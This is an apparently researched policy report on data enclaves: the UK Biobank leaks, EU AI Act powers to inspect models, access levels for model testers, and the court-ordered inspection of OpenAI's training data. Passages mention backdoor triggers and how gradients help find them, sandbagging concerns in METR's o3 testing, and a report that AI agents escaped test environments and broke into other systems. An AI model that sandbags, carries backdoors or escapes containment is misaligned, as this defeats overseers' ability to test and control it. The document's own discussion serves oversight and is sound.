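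*Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the privacy campaigners medConfidential, calls the committee's report neither comprehensive nor forensic. It points out that the committee's secretary was UK Biobank's own lawyer, and that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day but no other staff. These complaints are fair, and a good reason to be cautious about the report's more reassuring conclusions. Its admissions that embarrass UK Biobank, including the lack of any check on what people downloaded, are more convincing.

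### Did anyone check what left?

In 2024 UK Biobank marked its own data files as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to export their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. A user could open a table of participants, alter it, save it as a new file and download it as a "result". UK Biobank believes the people behind all three listings modified the data before exporting it.

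Sources differ on whether this was allowed. According to Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a minister told the House of Commons it was "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. The committee's report, published six weeks later, says the exports broke UK Biobank's rules and that two of the people responsible weren't registered researchers. The hospitals had approval, as the minister said, but the people using the accounts didn't.

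Nobody reviewed the files before they left the platform. The company that ran it checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. An independent expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email. In March, a month before the sales came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had already described the platform as a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

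UK Biobank never let anyone download the full genetic sequences, so *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)*, by the campaign group medConfidential (2026), exaggerates when it says the charity let users download whatever they wanted.

UK Biobank, NHS England and the government knew about the missing check, and in 2025 they agreed that the platform wouldn't offer GP records until one was in place. But in March of that year NHS England had audited how UK Biobank handled the other NHS records it held, including hospital records, and rated the risk "low". The auditors looked at the paperwork for 25 institutions and found two breaches of the agreement covering those records. One was that UK Biobank didn't ask institutions for enough evidence that they had destroyed their copies, and neither was about files leaving the platform.

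### The files on GitHub

The earlier leaks mostly involved copies that researchers already had. Journals often ask authors to publish their code, so researchers post it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some accidentally posted participants' data with it. UK Biobank's chief executive says in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026) that the charity first found such a file in 2022 and found more as journals encouraged more researchers to share their code.

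UK Biobank has sent at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (2026). The number of leaks is probably much higher. In the Hacker News thread *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, Rocher explained that the charity uses the notices as a last resort, for GitHub users it can't identify and who probably never had permission to use the data. medConfidential says the data has appeared online over 500 times and that UK Biobank has admitted this.

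Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes one file that listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants. A Guardian reporter tested whether someone could be identified from it. A volunteer told the reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find her hospital diagnoses.

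A rough calculation shows why so little information can be enough. Suppose the 400,000 people were born evenly over 30 years. That is 360 months, so about 1,100 people share each birth month. If one person in 5,000 had a particular operation in a particular month, the chance that anyone else matches both facts is only about 20%. (The 30 years and the one in 5,000 are invented.)

Collins replied that this wasn't a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had chosen to give the reporter her details. He also said UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly in 14 years. He is right that the reporter didn't pick out a stranger from the file. But a colleague, an ex-husband or an employer could easily know a volunteer's birthday and when she was in hospital, and wouldn't tell UK Biobank after looking her up. Rocher and Morley accuse the charity of playing down the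 risk, and on this point they have the better argument.

### Which controls failed

UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes. The table applies the framework to both kinds of leak.

| Dimension | Records for sale | Files on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | UK Biobank had approved them | UK Biobank had approved the projects that received copies |
| People | Unregistered people used registered researchers' accounts | Researchers were careless |
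| Setting | The platform let users download files they had made | Researchers kept copies on their own systems |
| Data | No names, but detailed health records | No names, but enough detail to find a volunteer |
| Outputs | Nobody checked files before they left | Nobody else had to check files before researchers posted them |

The sales began with a failure of people, but the lack of output checks did the most damage. If outputs had been properly checked, the postgraduate could still have used the borrowed login to read records and perhaps photograph some of them, but would have struggled to get half a million out. Stronger logins wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a researcher who lends a colleague a password can also pass on the code sent to a phone. An American research data center has some advantage here, because its cameras and on-site administrator make it harder to use someone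 else's login.

The GitHub files were mainly a failure of setting. UK Biobank could train researchers and threaten them, but it couldn't see what they did with files on their own computers. Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run a checking tool on new files before posting them to GitHub. That should reduce accidents, but it still relies on researchers remembering to use the tool.

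UK Biobank lacked one of the Five Safes controls before anyone borrowed a login. The sales therefore don't show that one failure brought down the other controls, though critics who compared the framework to a house of cards might see them as proof. In its report, UK Biobank describes "safe outputs" as reviewing researchers' publications and "safe settings" as a contract with strict security requirements. medConfidential notes that the usual definitions require someone to approve outputs before release and an environment that prevents unauthorised use. UK Biobank could list a measure under all five headings without having either, which supports the critics' complaint that the framework sets no objective standard.

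UK Biobank's first proposed fix was to limit the size of exported files and check exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. A size limit works well for the weights of a large AI model, which fill terabytes, but much less well for health records. Ten facts about each of 500,000 people, at four bytes a fact, take up 20 megabytes, about the size of a few high-quality images. Any limit loose enough for ordinary scientific work would probably let a table like that through.

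### How often does this happen?

UK Biobank gave copies of its data to researchers on more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and mid-2024. If each of the 500 exposures that medConfidential counts came from a different project, about one project in eight leaked. The real share is probably lower, since one team can post several files. The platform had thousands of project workspaces, and staff have traced the data and screenshots in the sale listings to only four projects. But UK Biobank discovered those by luck, so there may be others.

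None of this gives a breach rate for the American research data centers or for ONS's Secure Research Service, which don't let users download results without a check. Even a perfect record at one of these centers would prove less than it seems to. Imagine an enclave with 868 projects, the number ONS had in July 2026, and no breaches in any of them. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this, which puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about

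3 ÷ 868 ≈ 0.35%

or one project in 290. That also assumes the host notices every breach, including photographs of the screen.

### Closing the platform

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April 2026, at the government's request, and stopped analyses that were still running. It told researchers that it expected to reopen in early May, then aimed for September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that Collins announced on 22 October that an independent cybersecurity company had found the platform secure, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about a "staged reopening".

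The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of security.
4. Review how UK Biobank approves and oversees researchers.
5. Set up a dedicated security team.
6. Get researchers to delete the copies they downloaded, and audit some of them.
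7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into the risk of re-identification.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The board had set up the standing committee by the time the report came out. The charity also hired a company for the security review, and UK Biobank's *Security Review following a data incident* (2026) records the contract in July.

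Getting the old copies back is much harder. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the rules changed, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says institutions won't be allowed back onto the platform until they have met their obligations to delete data from finished projects. This gives institutions a good reason to comply unless they already have what they need. It's also too late for files that have already leaked online, as Rocher says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*.

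The new controls will slow down everyone else. Under the plan in Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, researchers won't be able to take any results out when the platform reopens. Staff will then start checking a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system should take over by early 2027. A more detailed timetable in the committee's report has the system finished between April and June. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, which would cost more than £4 million a year, assuming £50,000 for each.

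### What the closure cost researchers

After the closure, researchers wrote to UK Biobank about thesis deadlines, conference papers and grants with fixed end dates. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre in June that "work has ground to a halt" for PhD students and postdocs. UK Biobank has waived storage charges during the closure and promised every project six extra months, but an extension does little for a student whose funding runs out in the meantime. UK Biobank has also paused new data releases until the first half of 2027, according to its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

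UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure. If one in ten was in the middle of a project that needed the platform, a six-month closure would have interrupted about 1,400 person-years of work. The time lost would be less than that, because some of them will have found other things to do.

In April about 1,200 projects still had downloaded copies, and closing the platform did not secure them. The closure most affected the people who had moved to the safer system.

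Some research doesn't suit the platform even when the platform is open. Thomas develops new ways to measure organs from scans, and says the models can take months to build and run, which isn't feasible on the platform. About 200 institutions have exemptions that let them keep working on copies of the data, typically until the end of 2026. Thomas says her kind of work would stop without one. She has an obvious interest in keeping the exemption, but a host that refuses all exceptions will lose some research, while allowing them leaves more copies at risk.

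John Danesh, an epidemiologist on UK Biobank's access committee, says restricting access delays discoveries, a harm that is real but rarely visible. The press covers leaks but rarely reports that a treatment arrived a year late. That probably makes hosts too cautious after a scandal, and perhaps not cautious enough before one.

By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact, or about one in 2,700, had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

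### What could a regulator wait for?

Long closures are unusual, but every project has to wait for approval. At an American research data center, approval and security clearance can take six or seven months in total. At ONS, approving a project and preparing its data typically take about 13 weeks.

Suppose a regulator has 90 days to decide whether a developer may release a new AI model. Its inspectors would get access months after the deadline under the American timetable and a few days after it under the British one.

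A regulator could avoid most of these delays by preparing before it needs to inspect anything. It could get its inspectors cleared and have the developer keep a secure room ready with standard software installed. The law could specify in advance which kinds of questions justify an examination, so that nobody has to write a proposal and wait for a panel to read it.

Results couldn't be checked in advance. If each request took six weeks, as it typically does at the American centers, inspectors could get at most two sets of results out in 90 days, and only if they did almost no work in between. OpenSAFELY usually takes less than a week, which would be tolerable. The regulator could also clear the official who makes the final decision, so that she could see the evidence in the room. Then only the written decision would have to leave before the deadline.

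A six-month closure like UK Biobank's would be a bigger problem, because the regulator has only three months. Closing the platform was reasonable for UK Biobank, since most medical research can wait. A developer that hosts its own examination might also have a real security problem, but it could use a small one as an excuse to shut the inspectors out. One solution is to pause the regulator's deadline and forbid the developer to release the model until the enclave reopens, which would give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. This wouldn't work for a model already on sale, because the developer would keep earning money from it while the inspectors waited.

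## What access to AI models can regulators demand, and what does each kind reveal?

Clearing inspectors and preparing a secure room in advance only helps if the inspectors can then see what they need. They might need to ask the AI model questions, retrain it, read the numbers it computes internally as it runs, or search the text it was trained on. The EU has had the power to demand most of this access since August 2026, but there is no sign that it has done so. In the UK and the US, access still depends mostly on the developer's agreement.

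### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. They meant the scale for outside testers checking models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but a regulator could use it too.

| Level | What the examiner can do with the model | What the examiner learns about training data | An examination this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, switch off filters | Which risky topics the developer included or excluded | Test whether the model can plan a cyberattack |
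| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see how likely each word was, and train the model further | The same as AL1 | Train the model briefly to bring out a hidden ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internal numbers as it works | A detailed breakdown, and controlled searches of the data | Look for internal signs of lying, or search the data for hazardous material |

Even AL1 gives a tester much better access than a customer has. If a model won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, its safety training may have made it refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. A tester with AL1 can switch off the filter and try a version without the safety training. If that version can't answer either, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

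At AL2, the tester can see the probability of each word in an answer. Suppose a dangerous answer is four words long, and the model has a 10% chance of choosing each word after the ones before it. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who could only read answers would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with the probabilities can enter those four words and calculate the answer's chance with one query. This only works for wordings the tester has thought of, and the same dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

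The tester can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of her own. If a model does badly on a hacking test but does well after training on 50 solved problems, it probably had most of the ability already. If it took 50,000 problems, she couldn't tell whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the training.

AL3 adds full access to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, and to its gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the model or its input would change the result. Gradients help testers find backdoors, where a secret phrase makes a model behave differently. If the phrase is three tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Gradients can show which changes to a phrase move the model towards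 the bad behaviour, so a tester can use them to choose which phrases to try next, though she may still not find the right one.

The fullest disclosure of training data that Charnock and colleagues describe includes "controlled querying of datasets". An examiner could search for laboratory instructions that the developer claims to have removed, or for questions from a published safety test, because a model that has seen them may have memorised the answers. A simple text search would find exact copies but miss translations and paraphrases.

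In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that no leading company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and that outside testers had not tried white-box methods on any closed model. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements. Testing time was also short. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers treats 20 working days as appropriate for most tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

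### Are questions and answers enough?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit takes more than putting questions to a model and reading its answers. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and her choice reflects what she already suspects. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, she may also misjudge why the model gave a particular answer, because she doesn't know how the developer designed it. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to see inside the model and to get information about how the developer built and tested it, which they called outside-the-box access.

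Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which testers who altered a model's internals found harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. They also say that a backdoor is very hard to find by questioning the model, even if the tester has the whole training dataset. The experiments used open models, however. Casper also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent endorsement.

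*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) makes a weaker case for access to weights. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. His main example is METR, a US organisation that tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 and warned that its methods could not rule out sandbagging, where a model does badly on purpose. Uuk concludes that METR needed access to the model's internal reasoning. But if that means the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access, METR could have had it without access to the weights.

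In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, asking more questions sometimes helped more than deeper access did, which complicates the claim that deeper access is better. Examiners seem to need white-box access to look for hidden triggers or lies, but they could probably learn a lot about dangerous abilities from black-box access if developers gave them all of AL1 and enough time.

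### Which examinations need a large computer?

Anything that involves the model's behaviour needs the weights to be running. Take the imaginary model with a trillion weights again, which takes up 2 terabytes. If each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten chips can just about hold it. That's enough to ask questions and read some activations. Fine-tuning all the weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computer has to keep track of how each one is changing:

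1,000,000,000,000 × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes

That would take at least 80 chips. Cheaper methods leave the weights alone and train a small add-on, so they need far fewer.

Other examinations require only files. An inspector can use a laptop to read source code, internal test reports and records of how the developer filtered its data. She can also calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. She can then compare fingerprints to check that the model she tested is the same as the one on the company's servers.

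Searching training data takes an intermediate amount of computing. Suppose the data is 20 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each, or 80 terabytes. A server that reads a gigabyte a second could search all of it in about 22 hours, without any AI chips. More sophisticated searches, such as for paraphrases, would take much more computing.

A regulator who took a copy of the weights couldn't do much with it without the machines to run the model. She could rent machines from a cloud company, but that would put the weights on another company's computers. For most white-box work, it's simpler to use the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues point out that an examiner can do this by visiting or through a programming interface, with the weights staying on the developer's servers.

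### What could go wrong with each kind of access?

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts and published the results in May 2026. The table shows five of their eight types of risk. A dash means they didn't rate that combination.

| Type of access | Stealing the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Leaking something by accident |
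|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Settings and instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – |
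| Computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

A "high" rating means this kind of access is a main way to cause the harm, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean the harm is likely. The ratings are the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

They conclude that changing a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. But for a regulator, it may be one of the easier kinds to make safe, because the examiner can fine-tune a spare copy on the developer's machines, which the developer can then delete. Access to training data is harder to make safe, because someone who could learn how to build another model from the data and the methods for preparing it would not need to steal the original.

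Hurel and colleagues limited their Google-supported project to independent researchers and testing companies, leaving out government regulators. Some of their safeguards would also work for regulators, such as secure hardware and rooms from which nothing can be exported. Others are contracts, under which the tester accepts the developer's terms in return for access. A regulator with legal powers doesn't have to accept those terms, so the law has to impose the safeguards that a contract otherwise would.

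### What can the European Commission demand?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, including the ones behind the main chatbots. The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. Article 91 of the Act also lets it ask for any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*).

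*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to go further and evaluate a model itself. It can do this if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.

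The Act doesn't mention weights at this point. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does. It lets the Commission ask for:

- a programming interface or internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it

Access can include everything the developer's own staff have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. The developer must not impose technical constraints that seriously hinder access. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which would stop a developer from complying with a connection too slow to use.

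The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026).

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to an earlier draft because the Act mentions only interfaces and "further" means. It also argued that access to a model should be a last resort. That's a reasonable reading of the first situation, where the Commission must find the documents insufficient before it evaluates the model. But the Act doesn't set that condition for investigating systemic risks, so the Commission could start by evaluating the model.

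Uuk supported the broad list and wanted it to include versions of the model without safeguards, but the final text doesn't name them. A developer might argue that such a version is a different model from the one under investigation. The Commission could reply that the regulation's list isn't exhaustive and that the developer's staff use these versions.

### Could the Commission take a copy of the weights?

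Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation mentions copying, so they don't clearly require, permit or forbid it. "Access to model weights" could mean working with the weights on the developer's computers or receiving a copy.

Several provisions suggest that the Commission could hold a copy. Under the regulation, information sent to the Commission must normally travel by digital means. The Act's confidentiality rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, also require authorities to protect the data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it, which would be pointless if they never held any.

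But the same article lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary". If inspectors can run all their tests on the developer's machines, it's hard to see why the Commission strictly needs its own copy. The requirement for a minimum speed also makes most sense if the developer runs the model.

The Act does mention copies elsewhere. When police or immigration authorities build certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents must stay on their premises, but inspectors can see them or "obtain a copy thereof". Article 92 has no such wording, which suggests that lawmakers didn't intend it to include a right to a copy. This is the best argument for a developer that refuses to hand over the file, but it isn't conclusive, because the regulation's list of kinds of access is open-ended.

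On the sensible reading, the Commission can examine the weights without taking a copy and should normally do so. It might have a stronger case for a copy if a developer tampered with the tests or repeatedly cut off access. A court may eventually have to decide.

### What about training data?

The Act is clearer about training data for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. Article 74, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives national authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing data. Where appropriate, they can access the data remotely, with security safeguards.

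Article 92 contains no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, and the 2026 regulation doesn't mention training data either. The regulation gives the Commission access to the necessary "elements" of the model. A developer could argue that training data is used to make the model but isn't an element of it. The Commission could reply that the list in the regulation is open-ended, and that if the developer's staff can search the data, inspectors can too.

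Article 91 may be a better route, because its phrase "any additional information" could easily cover a list of sources or the results of a search. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the whole dataset, since the Commission can only ask for what it needs. A request for particular searches would be easier to defend than one for 80 terabytes of text.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act gives more sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The public gets only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training data, which wouldn't show whether the data included a particular test question.

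### Who watches the inspectors?

The regulation also lets the Commission order a developer to disable logs that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The draft's "disable and remove" became "disable" in the final text.

Uuk argues that a developer could use the logs to see what the Commission was testing and adjust the model's behaviour. For example, if inspectors spent a day asking about nerve agents, the developer could tighten the filter on that topic that night without telling them.

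CCIA Europe answers that companies also use logs to detect theft, and that the Act itself requires developers of the riskiest models to have adequate cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues likewise recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions to prevent theft. Both concerns are reasonable, but a log doesn't have to record everything. The developer could record that an inspector connected for three hours and took out 40 kilobytes, without recording what the inspector asked. An independent party could keep the full log and open it only if someone suspected a theft. The regulation allows for this, since the Commission can switch off logs only "to the extent necessary". CCIA Europe suggests controlled evaluation environments, which are in effect enclaves.

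The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and several duties bind them. They must:

- keep sensitive information confidential and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment
- follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which continues to apply after the work ends
- collect only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it
- declare their interests and stay independent of AI developers during the appointment

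The Commission must review an expert's contracts with AI developers from at least the previous 12 months, but a past contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. Developers can raise concerns about an expert, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who becomes compromised or careless.

The regulation doesn't stop an expert from joining a rival developer the week after the examination. Uuk proposed a 12-month ban, and the final text doesn't include one. The expert would still have to keep what she learned confidential, but it's hard to design a training method without being influenced by knowing that a competitor's works better. CCIA Europe had the same worry about experts who examine several competing companies. Under the final rules, the Commission has to consider an expert's previous evaluations, but it can still appoint her. The AI field is small, so a strict ban might leave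 the Commission with very few experts to appoint.

### Has the Commission used this power?

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It may open formal investigations in December or January.

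If the spokesperson was right, the Commission had made no access decision for either company at that point. The statement is weaker evidence about other developers, because the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish its access decisions. The Commission can request access without first opening a formal investigation, so the first decision could come with little warning.

It might also end up in court. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. If it doesn't, the Commission's detailed legal power to examine models could exclude one of the most obvious reasons for using it.

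In the meantime, the Commission can still put pressure on a developer by temporarily keeping its model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. CCIA Europe argued that the Act doesn't allow this for general-purpose models, but the measure stayed in.

### A secure environment for social media data

The EU already has rules under which researchers, rather than regulators, can study private companies' confidential data in something like an enclave. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can get unpublished data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which decides whether the platform must provide the data and how. One option is a secure processing environment,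 where the researcher works on the data under controlled conditions.

The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way of providing the data. This requirement is stronger than the British and Australian arrangements for government records, where the owner can refuse.

EU law defines a secure processing environment as one whose provider can supervise everything users do with the data, including displaying, downloading and exporting it. The AI regulation instead lets the Commission's inspectors switch off the developer's supervision. This difference makes sense because the developer is the suspect in the Commission's investigation, whereas a platform usually isn't the suspect in a researcher's study and has less opportunity to change the data while the researcher is looking at it. But the AI regulation doesn't replace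 the developer's supervision with anything else. It doesn't describe a secure environment, specify who should run one, or set rules for checking what inspectors take out. The Commission could include these terms in individual access decisions, but it would have to work them out each time.

### What can British and American bodies get?

The UK's AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The developers agreed to the testing. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. The government refocused the center on national security in 2025.

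Voluntary agreements can produce good access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes details of how their safeguards worked, known weaknesses, and several versions of the filters to attack. The companies benefited by getting free expert advice on fixing their products. But a developer has much less reason to volunteer for an examination that might keep its model off the market, and it can offer less access or time with the next model.

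Other regulators have powers that weren't designed for AI models but could cover parts of them. Britain's data protection regulator can inspect how a company handles personal data, which probably includes personal data used for training. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and other evidence when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could ask for the test results behind a misleading safety claim. Neither regulator's powers list weights, infrastructure and staff-level access, as the EU's do. American courts can also order a company to open its files to people working for its opponent in a lawsuit.

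## What happened when outsiders searched OpenAI's training data in a closed room?

In autumn 2024, lawyers and experts working for news publishers searched the text that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT. They travelled to a locked room in San Francisco to do this, and OpenAI kept custody of the data and the machines. A regulator could examine training data in much the same way without taking custody of it, although the publishers were OpenAI's opponents in court.

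The publishers say OpenAI copied their articles without permission. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying of other people's work. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and two months later it asked for documents showing how OpenAI had used its articles. OpenAI instead offered to let the Times inspect its training data. *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (Lieberman, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), written by the publishers' lawyers, quotes OpenAI as telling the judge on 12 September 2024 that it did "not currently have tools" to search the data efficiently. The judge ordered the two sides to set up what she called a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment where the publishers could search the data themselves.

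### The rules of the room

A group of authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had reached a similar agreement with OpenAI that September. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let outsiders view its training data. A magistrate judge in California adopted the authors' terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The publishers' terms are in *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), which the judge in that case approved on 4 October.

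Under that order, OpenAI had to be told an inspector's name five business days before her first visit. She showed photo identification, signed a confidentiality agreement, and signed a log when she entered and left. She couldn't bring in a phone, a camera, a drive or her own computer. OpenAI supplied a laptop that connected only to the computer holding the training data.

These arrangements resemble those at American research data centers, except in what people can take out. Researchers at those centers can't leave with handwritten notes. The people inspecting OpenAI's data could type notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a drive at the end of each day, while someone from OpenAI supervised. The notes could include file names and statistics, such as how many matches a search had found, but not any of the training text, and the inspectors couldn't write them in code.

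To take out some of the text itself, an inspector saved it in a folder called "Print Request" with its file name and line numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to hand over a copy or object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If it objected, the two sides had to discuss the request within three business days, and if they still disagreed, the inspectors could go to the judge. The host of a research enclave normally has the final say over what leaves, but giving that decision to a judge makes more sense when the host is under examination.

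The order also limited what OpenAI could learn about the inspectors' work. Its staff could watch them only from outside the room, to make sure nobody was recording or copying the data. OpenAI also had to provide an unmonitored second room nearby with internet access.

Lawyers for Anthropic and for a group of authors suing it proposed nearly the same rules for their case in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection Protocol* (Gillotte, Nath and colleagues, 2025). Under their version, which also covers source code, Anthropic has five business days to answer a request for extracts, and its lawyers shouldn't review the inspectors' electronic notes.

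### Searching hundreds of terabytes

OpenAI told the court that the training data was several hundred terabytes. If it was 300 terabytes, a computer reading a gigabyte a second would need about 83 hours to read it all once. The room was open from 8:30 to 5:00, so a search that ran only during those hours would take about ten working days. In its order, the court asked OpenAI to make a reasonable effort to let searches run day and night.

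The publishers' team started in October. In early November, they told the judge about nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they supplied and had shut down searches that were still running. If a dozen disruptions were spread evenly over a week, one would occur every 14 hours, and an 83-hour search would never finish unless the inspectors had written it to save its progress.

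OpenAI said the publishers' consultants had caused the disruptions by overwhelming the file system with badly written searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the consultants followed its advice on managing the computer's resources. It also said that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly, and that the publishers had requested hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some for handling audio and some that didn't exist. Both sides could be partly right, since badly written searches do the most damage on a system that can't handle them.

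Despite all this, the publishers had found millions of their works in the data by the start of November, after 27 person-days in the room. They could examine the data without holding a copy, but they didn't know how many works they had missed.

### The lost folders

OpenAI had given the publishers two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results on one of them. In a letter to the judge, quoted by Austin (2024) on the blog eDiscovery Today, the publishers reported the deletion and said their lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching since 1 November. The deletion can't have destroyed all of that work, because it affected only one machine.

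OpenAI recovered most of the files, but not their names or the folders they had been in. The publishers said that without these they couldn't use the results to work out where OpenAI had used their articles. For example, a file of 5,000 matching articles isn't much help if nobody knows which dataset the matches came from, because OpenAI may have used that dataset for one model and not another.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different explanation. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. According to OpenAI, no actual data was lost, and the Times only had to run the searches again.

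The two sides agree that the folder structure disappeared. Whoever was to blame, "only" is a bit dismissive when one search can take days. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* described the deletion as a mistake. Even an innocent mistake shows a weakness in the arrangement, because the inspectors' work was on a machine that OpenAI could change, and the rules stopped them from keeping a full backup outside the room. They could have kept one inside it, on a drive that OpenAI's engineers couldn't alter without an inspector present.

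### Who should do the searching, and who pays?

After the deletion, the publishers told the judge that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. They then spent three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run. According to Lieberman and colleagues, OpenAI handed over the results of searches of its training data for the publishers' articles nine months after telling the judge that it couldn't do such searches. Having OpenAI run the searches saved the publishers work, but they had to trust the company they were suing to search properly.

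The publishers also wanted records of 120 million ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the model repeated their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, partly because it said its technical costs would rise in proportion to the number of records.

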